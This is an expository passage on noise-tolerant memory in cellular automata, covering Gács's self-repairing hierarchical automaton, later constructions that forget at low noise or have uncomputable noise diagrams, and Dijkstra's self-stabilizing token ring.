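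Nobody has shown that a memory on a line must be so complicated, and the conjecture may still be true for very small rules. *Probabilistic cellular automata, invariant measures, and perfect sampling* (2010) raised this question for small sets of states and small neighbourhoods. For asynchronous updating, the simplest unsettled case has two states and cells that read only themselves and their right neighbours. Four numbers define such a rule, the probabilities that a cell becomes 1 after the pairs 11, 10, 01 and 00. *Time-Scaling, Ergodicity and Covariance Decay of Interacting Particle Systems* (2023) reduces the problem to four families with three parameters each, and finds that every rule in one family is ergodic. The general case was still a conjecture in *Ergodicity Criterion for One-Sided, One-Dimensional IPS with a Long-Lived State* (2025).

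## Gács's one-dimensional automaton

Gács refuted the positive-rates conjecture in 1986 by storing a timetable like Tsirelson's in the states of the cells themselves and adding rules that keep repairing it. He started from a short 1978 paper by Kurdyumov. According to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), that paper claimed to refute the conjecture but lacked detail, and Gács recalls that most researchers did not take it seriously. In 2001 he published a longer version of his construction, which works without a common clock and can start from a uniform line of cells.

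As in Gács's two-dimensional computer, the cells form colonies, and each colony simulates one cell of a more reliable automaton, called a "big cell". Toom's voting rule could repair the colonies' numbering on the plane, but no vote can do this on a line, so the repair needs several rules that work together.

### Fields and colonies

Gács treats each cell's state as a string of bits and divides it into fields, which work like the variables of a computer program. Gács's lecture slides use these:

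| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Information | the cell's share of the big cell's state |
| Address | the cell's position in its colony, from 0 to Q − 1 |
| Age | the current step of the work period, from 0 to U − 1 |
| Mail | data on their way to other cells |
| Workspace | intermediate results |
| Hold | three results waiting for a final vote |

A colony consists of Q neighbouring cells and simulates one step of its big cell in a work period of U steps. All cells follow the same transition rule, but the rule's instructions depend on a cell's address and age, so cells can do different jobs at different times. A typical instruction is to copy the left neighbour's mail field if the age is between 200 and 300 and the address is below Q/2.

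The fields also limit the damage from an error. Wrong data can travel from cell to cell only through the mail fields, and the information field normally changes only in the last step of a work period.

### One work period

The information fields of a colony hold the big cell's state three times, once in each third of the colony. During a work period, the colony goes through the following stages:

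1. It takes the majority of the three copies and writes the result into the workspace.
2. It fetches the states of the two neighbouring big cells through the mail fields.
3. It computes the big cell's next state from these three states.
4. It writes three copies of the result into the first hold field.

The colony then repeats all four stages twice, using the second and third hold fields. In the last step of the work period, each cell sets its information field to the majority of its three hold fields.

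Suppose that a short burst of errors hits a few neighbouring cells during the second repetition. It may spoil the entire second result, but the first and third are still right, so the final vote is too. The burst may also leave wrong information in the cells it hit. The matching cells in the other two thirds of the colony are correct, however, and outvote them at the next decoding. Idle steps between the stages keep a single burst from affecting two repetitions. A colony can therefore absorb one burst per work period, as long as no other burst hits it or its neighbours in that time. (The 1986 version keeps five copies of the information because this makes the proof easier.)

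A burst can also change addresses and ages, and the affected cells would then carry out the wrong instructions. Two rules prevent this. Call two neighbouring cells consistent if they have the same age and their addresses follow each other, with 0 following Q − 1. The Purge rule kills every run of consistent cells that is shorter than a certain length, which means that it marks them as vacant. The Heal rule revives a vacant cell next to a long enough run of live cells and gives it the address and age that fit. In a colony of eight cells, the addresses might change like this:

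before the burst: 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7

after the burst: 0 1 2 6 1 5 6 7

after Purge: 0 1 2 – – 5 6 7

after Heal: 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7

The runs on either side survive because they continue into the neighbouring colonies. In Gács's slides, the repair takes at most 3r steps after a burst of size r. Heal may revive some cells that Purge then kills again, so the proof requires more care than the example.

### From ε to Cε²

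Since a colony survives any single burst, its big cell goes wrong only if two separate bursts occur close together in space and time. As in Tsirelson's design, an error probability of ε therefore becomes at most about Cε² at the next level, where C now counts the pairs of bursts that could do harm. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and C = 1,000, the error probabilities at successive levels are

10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻²⁷, …

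In general, the error probability at level k is

εₖ = (Cε)^(2^(k−1)) / C,

which falls from level to level only if Cε is below 1.

Setting C to 1,000 keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too small for a real colony. A colony of 100 cells with a work period of 1,000 steps has 100,000 combinations of cell and step at which a fault can occur. There are about 5 × 10⁹ pairs of these combinations, so by this estimate ε must be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

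Colonies may also grow from level to level, in which case C grows as well. Gács's proof allows for this by removing isolated bursts of faults scale by scale, much as Taati's proof removes islands. In the version in his slides, the probability that faults left over at level k touch a given region of that level's size is below

2ε × 2^(−1.5ᵏ).

The base is 1.5 instead of 2 because part of the gain at each level offsets the larger number of pairs. At level 10, the bound is still only about 10⁻¹⁷ times ε. The 1986 paper proves a similar estimate under the noise condition of Toom's theorem, so the noise may have any bias.

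### An unlimited hierarchy in cells of fixed size

One level of colonies isn't enough, because on a long line a burst will eventually destroy an entire colony. The big cells must therefore form colonies too, which simulate still bigger cells, and so on without end. This whole hierarchy has to fit into base cells with a fixed number of states.

In an example Gács gave in 2001, each colony represents one big cell and consists of 31 cells that hold 12 bits each. Five of a cell's bits give its address and one carries information. The information bits of the first 12 cells in a colony spell out the 12-bit state of its big cell. That state begins with the big cell's own address, so this address is stored in the information bits of cells 0 to 4. For example, if a cell has address 8 in a colony that is number 17 in a colony of colonies, the number 17, or 10001 in binary, is spread over cells 0 to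 4 of its colony and is not stored in the cell itself. The address at the next level up is spread more widely, with one bit in cell 11 of each of the first five colonies.

Each level works more slowly than the one below it. If a work period has 1,000 steps, a level-2 cell takes one step for every 1,000 steps of a level-1 cell, a level-3 cell takes one for every million, and a level-4 cell takes one for every billion.

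The automaton stores a bit by keeping a copy in every cell at every level. The last step of each work period rewrites the copies in a colony to match the state of the big cell, so correct values pass down from more reliable levels to less reliable ones. After 500 million steps, the level-4 cell that contains a given base cell has not yet completed its first step, so it almost certainly still holds the original bit. If the corrections from level 4 to level 3, and then to levels 2 and 1, have worked in the right places, the base cell has the original bit too.

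For later times, the argument starts from a higher level. Gács chooses the parameters so that the top cell in this chain has lost its bit with probability below 1/6, and the probabilities of a failed correction at all lower levels add up to less than 1/6. The base cell is therefore right with probability above 2/3 at any time, as the test for remembering requires.

### Why the program is part of the rule

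In the third stage of a work period, the colony computes the transition rule of its big cell. The simplest method, a lookup table, would require too many states. If a big cell has s states, a table for all combinations of three neighbours has s³ entries. The colony would need more than s³ cells to hold it, each with its own address, so a base cell would have more than s³ states. Each level would then need far more states than the level above, and no fixed number of states at the bottom could support an endless hierarchy.

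A short program can replace the table, but noise can corrupt a program stored in the cells. A colony with a damaged program would simulate a different automaton and might never recover. Gács instead made the program part of the transition rule, which transient faults do not change.

Let R be the text of all the rules, including Purge and Heal. One special instruction in R sets a cell's workspace to the bit of R whose number is in the cell's index field. A base cell can carry out this instruction in a single step because its transition rule contains R. At each computing stage, the colony

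- writes a fixed interpreter program into its workspace,
- writes out R bit by bit, using the special instruction,
- adds the number of the next level and the states of the three big cells, and
- runs the interpreter, which applies R to these states.

If R calls for the special instruction during this run, the interpreter looks up the required bit in the copy of R that the colony just wrote. The big cell therefore follows the same rules as the base cells and can also write R, as can the cells at every higher level. The definition isn't circular, because R contains only the name of the special instruction, not a second copy of itself.

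Gács calls this forced self-simulation. Even if noise has filled the whole workspace with errors, the colony overwrites them with the correct program the next time it computes, as long as its addresses and ages are correct. The automaton can still run any other program as ordinary data, so it remains a general-purpose computer.

### Rebuilding wrecked colonies

A large burst can destroy the addresses and ages of several colonies at once. Their big cells then no longer exist, so the higher levels cannot repair the damage directly. The base cells first have to restore the colonies, and the remains of the old ones may obstruct this.

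Two slower rules handle this. If a cell is inconsistent with a neighbour inside its own colony, and Heal does not fix the problem promptly, the Decay rule kills the cell. Its death exposes the next cell to the same problem. Suppose that a burst leaves only the first three cells of a colony:

after the burst: 0 1 2 – – – – –

after more Decay: 0 1 – – – – – –

later: 0 – – – – – – –

in the end: – – – – – – – –

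Decay stops at the edge of the neighbouring colony, because a complete colony may have empty space next to it. The Grow rule then lets that colony extend an arm of consistent cells into the empty space. If the arm reaches the length of a full colony in time, it becomes a new colony; otherwise its cells die. The new colony starts without the lost big cell's information, which the next level restores. At that level the big cell is one of many, and Heal and the majority vote handle its loss as a small burst.

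Noise can also create complete colonies in the wrong place. With eight cells to a colony, for example, it might replace the colonies at positions 8 to 15 and 16 to 23 with a single one at positions 12 to 19. The cells of the new colony are consistent with each other, and its edges look like those of any colony beside an empty space, so no base cell can detect the mistake. Gács compares such cases to viruses and cancer.

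In his solution, the misplaced colony removes itself. Forced self-simulation makes even this colony simulate a big cell that follows the standard rules, including Purge. The big cell is not aligned with the big cells around it, so it belongs to a run that is too short, and its own Purge rule kills it. Each of the colony's cells records this result in all three repetitions, and after a final majority vote the whole colony dies. If noise has created a long row of misplaced colonies that fit together, their big cells survive this Purge, but the same process can remove the row at a higher level.

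This required Gács to generalize the definition of a cellular automaton. On an ordinary lattice, a colony shifted by half its length would not represent any cell, so no rule would apply to it. In the generalized version, cells have a width and can sit at any position as long as they do not overlap, so a misplaced colony still represents a cell. The base level is an ordinary cellular automaton, and only the higher levels need this freedom.

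The four rules can conflict. For example, a growing arm may meet a healthy colony just as a burst has damaged that colony's edge, and take over the damaged cells. One remedy is to make Heal stronger than Grow, so that it kills growing cells in its way. Another is to make arms grow in a zigzag, 2c steps forward and c steps back, which gives the healthy colony time to recover. Most other conflicts disappear because Purge and Heal are fast but reach only a short distance, while Decay and Grow are slow.

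The proof must show that nothing left over from a large burst can block the rebuilding forever. The Attribution Lemma serves this purpose by stating that, after a while, every live cell belongs to a complete colony or to an arm growing from one. The only exceptions are germs, the seeds of new colonies in the self-organizing version. Gács calls the lemma the messiest part of the self-stabilization.

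The idea is to follow a live cell back in time. Either the cell was already alive a moment earlier, or it got its address and age from a consistent neighbour, so a path leads back from it through live, consistent cells. Purge ensures that the path can go around any small burst. If the path never reached a complete colony, it would have to run through an incomplete one with a gap that Heal had not closed. But Decay widens such a gap until it reaches the colony's edge, which would have cut the path. The path therefore leads to a complete colony, and following that colony forward in time shows that the original cell belongs to it or to an arm growing from it.

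Recovery then proceeds from small scales to large ones. Once the cells at one level behave predictably again, Decay clears the broken colonies, Grow fills the empty spaces, and complete colonies soon simulate the next level correctly.

The hierarchy also solves the problem of an island's two ends, because a cell at a boundary no longer has to determine which side is the island. A wrong region of any size is small compared with the colonies of some level, and the rules at that level can remove it as they would a short burst.

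### What the theorems guarantee

In his first theorem of 1986, Gács proved that some one-dimensional automaton has two noise-free histories that differ in every cell at every step. If the automaton starts in one of them, the probability that any given cell departs from that history at any given time is below a bound that goes to zero with the noise rate. An observer can therefore recover the original bit from a single cell at any later time. This refutes the conjecture for synchronous updating. The initial state of each history encodes the whole hierarchy, so it is not a plain line of 0s or 1s.

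The second theorem covers computation, which runs at a level where faults are so rare that one is unlikely before the computation ends. In the sequence with C = 1,000, a computation with 1,000 cells and a billion steps has 10¹² chances to go wrong. At level 3, where the error probability is 10⁻¹⁵, its probability of failure is at most about one in a thousand. A computation of size 10²⁴ needs only one more level for the same reliability. The number of levels thus grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's size, and the overheads in space and time are each a power of the logarithm of that size.

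Gács reduced the space overhead to a constant factor in 2001. He used a code of the Reed–Solomon type, in which 2t extra symbols are enough to correct any t wrong ones, rather than keeping three copies, which would triple the space at every level. Longer colonies need a smaller fraction of extra symbols, and these fractions have a finite sum over all levels. If they added up to 0.2, for example, the total space would grow by a factor of at most e⁰·², or about 1.22. The time overhead is slightly more than a power of the logarithm of the computing time.

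On a finite ring the hierarchy has to stop at the largest colonies that fit. For a ring of N cells that stores one symbol per cell, Gács proves that the probability of finding a given symbol wrong at time t is below

d₁ε + t × ε^h(N), with h(N) = N^(c / log log N),

for some positive constants c and d₁. The first term covers recent damage and does not grow with time. The second limits the lifetime, which is on the order of

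(1/ε)^h(N)

if ε is small enough. The exponent h(N) grows faster than any power of log N but more slowly than any fixed power of N. Adding cells therefore lengthens the guaranteed lifetime faster than any power of N, but more slowly than in Toom's rule, where the lifetime is exponential in the square root of the number of cells.

The form of h(N) is consistent with colonies whose size grows slowly with the level. If a colony at level k has kᵃ cells for some constant a, a ring of N cells has room for a number of levels proportional to log N / log log N. Each level multiplies the exponent of ε by a constant, so the final exponent has a form like h(N). Tsirelson's blocks always contain three cells, so his exponent is a fixed power of the line's length, about L^0.63.

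### Without a clock or a prepared start

The 1986 theorem left open the asynchronous form of the conjecture, in which cells change at random times, and Gács refuted that form in 2001. In his main model, the time between two changes of a cell may vary between half a unit and one unit, with rare exceptions. A further theorem shows that cells updating at completely random times can imitate this model. The noise is more restricted in the fully random version, where it shifts the rate of each possible change by a fixed amount below ε.

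The waiting scheme described for the three-dimensional computer lets the workspace compute correctly in whatever order the cells update, but asynchrony causes more trouble in the rest of the construction. Heal has to restore ages that fit the neighbours' ages while the neighbours' ages keep changing, and neighbouring colonies can be at different stages when they exchange messages. Colonies separated by a gap extend temporary arms to communicate, and chance can affect which of a neighbour's successive states an arm picks up.

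The other new result is a self-organizing version, in which every cell starts in the same state, containing a short message. All the theorems so far start from a complete hierarchy that the designer has encoded into the cells. In the self-organizing version there are no big cells at first, but with the help of random bits, germs grow into colonies, whose big cells then form colonies of their own. Regions with different numbers of levels exist side by side, and the number of levels generally grows with time.

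During this process the message is less secure. On an infinite line, the probability that a given cell has the wrong message at time t is at most a constant times

ε + min(t²ε, t^(−0.4)).

Early on, errors accumulate because there is little organization to correct them, and the bound grows as t²ε. Later the bound follows the t^(−0.4) term, which limits the probability that the organization has not yet reached the level it needs. For ε = 10⁻¹², both terms equal 0.01 after 100,000 steps, and the second falls to about 0.00025 after a billion. The smaller of the two terms peaks at ε^(1/6), so reducing ε helps only slowly.

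### Length, errors and simulations

Gács's 1986 paper is 64 pages long, and in it he warned that the proof is even more complex than readers would expect from the task. The 2001 paper is 223 pages long. In it, he thanks the logician Robert Solovay for finding important errors in a draft. Lawrence Gray, who had proved that simpler rules forget their initial state, refereed the paper and discussed it with Gács in detail. Gray also wrote a reader's guide, which *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* describes as a condensed version that leaves out most technical details.

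Later research treats the result as established. Miękisz and Taati cite Gács's theorem on computation as an alternative to stacking planes, one that saves two dimensions but needs a much more sophisticated encoding. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* reports that Gács and Ilir Çapuni used the same ideas to design Turing machines that tolerate faults. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) builds on Gács's automaton and notes that its equilibrium states under noise are still not fully understood.

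The construction also runs very slowly. In the first stage of the 1986 design, the colony carries out a complete Heal after every step of its main program, and a complete Purge after every step of Heal. Purge takes about 2w² steps and Heal about 2w³, where w is a parameter that must be large for the proof to work. With w = 10, each step of the main program takes about 400,000 steps of the cells. The theorems guarantee that some positive noise threshold exists, but they don't indicate its size.

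In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) simulated part of Gray's version. They explain that the automaton had seemed difficult to run or analyse because of its size and complicated rules.

The simulation covers only part of the automaton, so it does not confirm the theorem or show how much noise the full automaton would tolerate. The paper also describes the automaton as stable against any amount of noise, but the theorem requires the noise to be low.

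Bušić and colleagues give a much smaller figure for Gács's own automaton, 2¹⁸ states, or about 260,000. This is hard to reconcile with the first stage of the 1986 design. Even with w = 4, a colony in that stage has 80 cells and a work period of 344,817 steps, so address and age alone have more than 27 million combinations.

A simpler example would make the result easier to check and test. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* reported in 2013 that all attempts to find one had failed. *Strictly local one-dimensional topological quantum error correction with symmetry-constrained cellular automata* (2017) also reported that none was known, and described a widespread belief that any memory on a line must use Gács's main mechanisms in some form. Gács found it surprising that keeping one bit on a line seems to require all the organization of a reliable computer. Bušić and colleagues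 suggest first looking for a noise-free rule that can always identify the initial majority on an infinite line, since such a rule might also lead to a simple memory that withstands noise.

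## One-dimensional automata whose memory fails at lower noise

Every proof of memory described so far holds below some noise threshold. For some rules, it is easy to show that an automaton that remembers at one noise rate also remembers at every lower rate. This is the case when the rule is monotone, the lattice stores 0, and noise only turns cells to 1. Two copies at different noise rates can share random choices, so that every error in the quieter copy also occurs in the noisier one. The quieter copy then never has a 1 where the noisier copy has a 0, so it remembers at least as well. Gács notes that monotonicity gives Stavskaya's rule a single critical noise rate, with memory below it and forgetting above it.

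The argument fails for rules that are not monotone, because one error can undo the damage from another. Gács's automaton is not monotone, but his theorem still covers all low noise rates because it assumes only an upper limit on the probability of errors. A guarantee at one rate therefore extends to every lower rate.

At very high noise, every automaton forgets. Suppose that each cell reads three cells, and that noise then replaces the result with a random state with probability ε. A replaced state does not depend on the past, and any other state depends on at most three cells one step earlier. Tracing a cell's state back t steps therefore leads to at most

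(3(1 − ε))ᵗ

cells on average, which goes to zero if ε is above 2/3. Neither argument covers the rates in between.

### Counters that erase the memory

In *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, published in January 2026, Hugo Marsan, Mathieu Sablik and Ilkka Törmä disproved the general belief. Their one-dimensional automaton loses its memory when the noise rate ε is low, keeps it when ε is higher, and loses it again when ε is very high. As before, ε is the probability that noise replaces a cell's state with a random one. They leave Gács's automaton unchanged, including its colonies and self-simulation, and give each cell a second layer, which interferes with Gács's automaton.

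The second layer normally holds a counter that runs from 0 to k − 1 and then starts again. Whenever the counter reaches 0, the rule erases the cell's Gács layer by setting it to a fixed symbol. The second layer can also hold an arrow with a timer. The arrow moves one cell to the right at each step while its timer goes up by one, and it sets the counters of the cells it passes to match the timer. It disappears when the timer reaches ak, where a is a second parameter. With k = 10, an arrow whose timer stands at 6 has this effect on four cells:

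start: →6 2 9 4

step 1: 7 →7 0 5

step 2: 8 8 →8 6

step 3: 9 9 9 →9

step 4: 0 0 0 0

Before the arrow passes, the counters reach 0 at different times, as the third cell's does at step 1. Gács's rules can repair such isolated erasures. After the arrow has passed, all four cells erase their Gács layers at the same time, once every ten steps.

A synchronized block of more than k cells is a barrier. Information in the Gács layer moves at most one cell per step, so it cannot cross the block in the k steps between two erasures. Information trapped between two long-lived barriers disappears when new arrows synchronize the cells between them too.

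Low noise does not by itself make barriers rare. New arrows come only from errors, but breaking up a barrier also takes errors, so at low noise both events become rarer in the same proportion. The balance between them depends on the parameter a. An error puts an arrow in the second layer with probability a/(a + 1), and an arrow with a random timer synchronizes about ak/2 cells on average if no other error stops it.

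The proof of forgetting starts from a single cell and traces the left and right borders of the region that could still influence it back in time. A border moves inwards when it meets a suitable synchronized block. For the right border, events that create such a block are about a/4 times as likely as events that spoil one, however low the noise. If a is large enough, the two borders drift towards each other and eventually cross, and nothing that happened before the crossing can affect the cell.

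### How noise sustains the memory

At a higher noise rate, errors hit the counters so often that blocks break up within k steps. The counters become nearly random, so the erasures strike scattered cells at unrelated times. If k is large, these erasures add only a little noise to the Gács layer, which can correct it. The noise protects the memory by breaking up the synchronized erasures that would destroy it. The learned two-dimensional rule D, found by Pajouheshgar and colleagues, also needs noise to retain its memory.

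To prove that the automaton remembers, Marsan and colleagues start from a rate ε_c at which Gács's theorem guarantees memory. They show that, for large enough k and a suitable noise rate, counters erase all the cells of a given set S at a given step with probability at most (ε_c/2)^|S|, whatever happened earlier in the Gács layer. They also keep the rate of direct errors below ε_c/2. Each cell of S can then go wrong in two ways, which gives 2^|S| combinations, so

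P(all cells of S go wrong) ≤ 2^|S| × (ε_c/2)^|S| = ε_c^|S|.

This is the noise condition that Gács's theorem requires.

The proof sets the noise rate ε₂ to 1/ln ln ln k, which is convenient but makes the counters extremely large. Even for ε₂ = 0.1, which is probably far more than Gács's automaton tolerates, k would have more than 10⁹⁵⁶⁵ digits. This half of the proof does not depend on the value of a, so one can fix k and ε₂ first and then make a large enough that the automaton forgets at low noise.

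The theorem gives three rates, ε₁ < ε₂ < ε₃. The automaton forgets at every positive rate below ε₁, remembers at ε₂, and forgets at every rate above ε₃. By the count above, ε₃ can be 2/3. At least one transition therefore lies between ε₁ and ε₂, and at least one between ε₂ and 2/3. The paper does not calculate ε₁. It proves memory only at ε₂, so there may be more than two transitions.

Gács's own automaton may also switch between remembering and forgetting more than once. It remembers at low noise and forgets above 2/3, but nobody knows how many times it switches in between. Marsan and colleagues ask which sets of noise rates can be exactly those at which some automaton forgets. They consider it plausible that their construction would also work in two or more dimensions with Toom's rule in place of Gács's automaton. This would make the question easier to study, although tracing the borders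 would need a new argument.

### No general test for forgetting

Even at a known noise rate, no algorithm can determine for every automaton whether it forgets. Gács credits Kurdyumov with the first such result, a 1980 proof that ergodicity is undecidable. The problem is undecidable even if every transition has probability 0, ½ or 1. Toom strengthened the result in 2000 and proved a similar one for asynchronous updating.

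Even for an automaton without noise, no algorithm can decide whether it has only one stationary distribution, which is a probability distribution over configurations that the rule leaves unchanged. Törmä proved this in *A Uniquely Ergodic Cellular Automaton* by building on Gács's self-simulation.

Marcovici and Taati (2026) show in *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* that an automaton forgets exponentially fast if every transition has positive probability and it has a stationary distribution in which the cells are independent. The time a finite region needs to forget then grows only with the logarithm of the region's diameter. But in two or more dimensions, no algorithm can tell which automata meet this condition.

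In each of these results, the algorithm has to classify a rule from its description. The results don't rule out that a single, fully understood rule could have a simple chart of the noise rates at which it remembers and forgets.

### How a fixed circuit can sense the noise rate

In *Undecidable quantum storage*, Douglas and Mghirbi (2026) proved that even one fixed rule can have a noise diagram that no algorithm can compute. They build on their earlier preprint, *One noisy cellular automaton with an uncomputable noise diagram*, which uses the noise rate to control whether a classical automaton retains its memory. A later version adapts Gács's automaton to do this in one dimension.

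The new paper extends the method to circuits that store a qubit. Every site of the lattice repeats the same fixed schedule of local operations, and noise can affect any part after any operation, including the classical parts that control the correction. Several AI models assisted with the work, and the proof checker Lean verified some of the lemmas but not the main theorems.

The circuit never receives the noise rate as an input. In the higher-dimensional versions, it estimates the rate from rows of different lengths. A register starts each row with the value "low", and the cells copy it along the row. Noise may refresh it on the way with a random value, which is nearly always "high". If this happens with probability μ at each cell, the chance of at least one refresh in a row of ℓ cells is

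1 − (1 − μ)^ℓ.

Douglas and Mghirbi give the example of μ = 1/1000, where a row of 31 cells has a refresh about 3% of the time and a row of 127 cells about 12% of the time. The table extends the calculation to longer rows and to noise a quarter as strong.

| Cells in the row | Chance of a refresh, μ = 1/1000 | Chance of a refresh, μ = 1/4000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 127 | 12% | 3% |
| 511 | 40% | 12% |
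| 2,047 | 87% | 40% |

A single register gives little evidence of row length, but counting refreshes across many parallel registers distinguishes the two lengths. At μ = 1/1000, about 30 of 1,000 registers would show a refresh after 31 cells, and about 120 after 127 cells, so a threshold of 70 would separate the two cases reliably. If μ falls to 1/4000, the same threshold separates rows of 127 cells from rows of 511. The row length at which the count crosses the threshold therefore indicates the scale of the noise, and the cells can find that length by local tests.

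### From noise rate to computation

From some point on, each row length in this series corresponds to one input n of a universal Turing machine. For every n, the tests select the same length, and hence the same input, at all noise rates in some interval Iₙ. The circuit then simulates the machine on that input.

The cells record the simulation as a pattern and check it locally. If the machine never halts, the pattern can continue indefinitely, and the circuit keeps correcting errors in the qubit. If the machine halts, the cells cannot continue the pattern without breaking a local rule, so they write a rejection symbol, which spreads and makes the cells reset their quantum data. A user cannot avoid this by preparing a simulation of some other input on which the machine never halts, because the tests reject a simulation that does not fit the noise rate.

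The ring version has two classical layers adapted from Gács's automaton. One determines which correction step each site carries out, and the other runs the selected computation. In every round, each site resets its qubits unless it reads a valid symbol of that computation.

Fidelity measures how well the qubit is stored, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. Measuring the qubit and keeping only the classical result gives a fidelity of at most ½. If the machine runs forever on input n, the circuit keeps the fidelity at 15/16 or more throughout Iₙ, for a time that grows without limit with the size of the lattice, at least linearly on a ring and exponentially in six dimensions. If the machine halts, the fidelity falls arbitrarily close to ½ within a time that does not depend on the size of the lattice, whatever state the qubit was encoded in.

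### Remembering and forgetting all the way down to zero

No algorithm can decide for every n whether a universal machine halts (the halting problem), and this has two consequences for the circuit.

First, the circuit has no noise threshold. If the machine halted on only finitely many inputs, or ran forever on only finitely many, one could solve the halting problem with a finite list of those inputs. There are therefore infinitely many remembering intervals and infinitely many forgetting intervals. The intervals approach zero as n grows, so both kinds occur below every positive noise rate. As the noise decreases toward zero, this circuit keeps switching between remembering and forgetting, whereas the automaton of Marsan and colleagues forgets at all sufficiently low rates.

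The second consequence is that no algorithm can compute the chart. The intervals are computable whether or not the machine halts, so an algorithm that could determine from a noise rate whether the storage time grows without limit could solve the halting problem by checking the midpoint of each interval. The rates between the intervals remain unclassified.

For some of the circuits, including the one on a ring, Douglas and Mghirbi also show that no finite number of successful calculations can establish in general that the promised fidelity always holds for a particular method of encoding and recovery. Simulating ever larger lattices would therefore not prove it. An exact calculation for a single lattice size, time and noise rate can, however, prove that it fails.

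### Why the threshold theorems still hold

These results are consistent with the theorems about Toom's rule, Gács's automaton and quantum error correction, each of which concerns a particular construction. The new circuits fail at low noise because their designers built in a mechanism that erases the data. Without this mechanism and the computation that controls it, the ring circuit of Douglas and Mghirbi stores a qubit at every sufficiently low noise rate for a time proportional to the length of the ring, if it starts with its hierarchy already in place. This partly answers the question of Dünnweber and colleagues about whether their two-dimensional quantum automaton has a one-dimensional counterpart.

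The circuits are also existence proofs, far too impractical to build. Each site needs an enormous number of qubits, and the operations act over very large distances. In six dimensions, the proof requires that noise refresh a site's sampling registers with a probability per round below a number of order 10⁻⁵⁷⁸⁷⁹².

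## Dijkstra's token ring

Unlike the automata described so far, a self-stabilizing system has to recover only after faults stop. Edsger Dijkstra introduced this problem in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (Dijkstra, 1974) and solved it for a ring of machines.

Each machine in the ring can read only its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Exactly one machine at a time should have permission to act, for example to use a shared printer, and the permission should keep travelling around the ring so that every machine gets a turn. This would be easy with a shared memory, because each machine could check the state of the whole system before acting.

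A natural design is to pass a message, called a token, around the ring and let only its holder act. A fault that destroys the token then stops every machine permanently, and a fault that creates a second token may leave both circulating forever. Dijkstra wrote that when the systems he knew of without central control got into a wrong state, they could stay in one forever, and usually did.

### What self-stabilizing means

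A token in Dijkstra's ring is a privilege, which a machine has whenever its own state and its neighbours' states satisfy a certain condition. A machine with a privilege can move to a new state that depends on those same states. A scheduler called the daemon repeatedly selects one of the privileges present, and the machine with that privilege moves. The daemon represents the unknown relative speeds of the machines, so a proof has to cover every possible sequence of selections.

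The designer decides which states of the whole ring are legitimate, subject to four requirements:

1. Every legitimate state has at least one privilege.
2. Every possible move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
3. Every privilege is present in at least one legitimate state.
4. From any legitimate state, some sequence of moves leads to any other.

A system is self-stabilizing if, from every initial state and for every sequence of selections, at least one privilege is always present and the system reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves. Lecturers often divide this guarantee into convergence and closure, as Blin (2023) does in *Dijkstra's Token Ring*. Convergence means that the system reaches a legitimate state from any other state, and closure (requirement 2) means that it then stays in legitimate states.

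The definition does not mention faults, but whatever state the last transient fault leaves behind counts as the initial state.

Self-stabilization requires the machines to keep checking forever. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics prove that a self-stabilizing algorithm cannot terminate unless each machine has a single output that is always correct. Otherwise, a transient fault could put a machine into a state in which it has already stopped with the wrong output, and the machine would never correct the error.

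### The K-state algorithm

Dijkstra's paper contains three algorithms. In the simplest, N + 1 machines are numbered 0 to N around a ring, so the left neighbour of machine 0 is machine N. Each machine i holds a value xᵢ between 0 and K − 1. Machine 0, the bottom machine, follows a different rule from the others, because the daemon could keep a ring of identical machines symmetrical forever.

- Bottom machine: if x₀ = x_N, add 1 to x₀ modulo K, so that 0 follows K − 1.
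- Every other machine: if xᵢ ≠ xᵢ₋₁, copy xᵢ₋₁.

The condition in each rule is the privilege. In *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973), his first account of the algorithm, Dijkstra explains that the rules only test whether values are equal because the counters wrap around to 0, so it makes no sense to ask which of two values is larger.

Suppose that four machines with K = 4 start in the states 2, 0, 3, 2. Every machine then has a privilege. If the daemon selects machine 1 and then machine 2, a single privilege remains:

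| Move | Machine that moves | States of machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 2 0 3 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 2 3 2 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 2 2 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 2 2 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 3 2 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 3 3 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 3 3 3 | 0 |

Move 2 removes two privileges at once, because machine 2 takes the value that machine 3 already holds. From then on only one machine can move, so the daemon has no choice. Moves 3 to 6 take the privilege once around the ring and raise every value by 1. After four such circuits, the ring returns to 2 2 2 2.

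The daemon can also delay convergence. From the same start, it could select the machines in this order:

| Move | Machine that moves | States of machines 0 to 3 | Number of privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 2 0 3 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 0 3 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 0 3 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 0 0 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 3 0 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 3 0 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 3 0 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 3 3 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 0 3 0 | 3 |
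| 9 | 0 | 1 0 3 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 0 3 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 0 0 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 1 0 3 | 2 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 |

The daemon works from right to left, which shifts the whole pattern one place to the right and loses only the last value. Machines 3, 2 and 1 initially hold 2, 3 and 0, the values that machine 3 must hold in turn for the bottom machine to make its first three moves. After move 9 the bottom machine holds 1, which no other machine holds, and it cannot move again until a 1 reaches machine 3.

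Until the ring converges, several machines have privileges, and the guarantee does not prevent them from all using the printer at the same time. A machine also cannot detect when the ring has converged, because a machine whose state differs from its left neighbour's reads the same values whether or not other machines have privileges.

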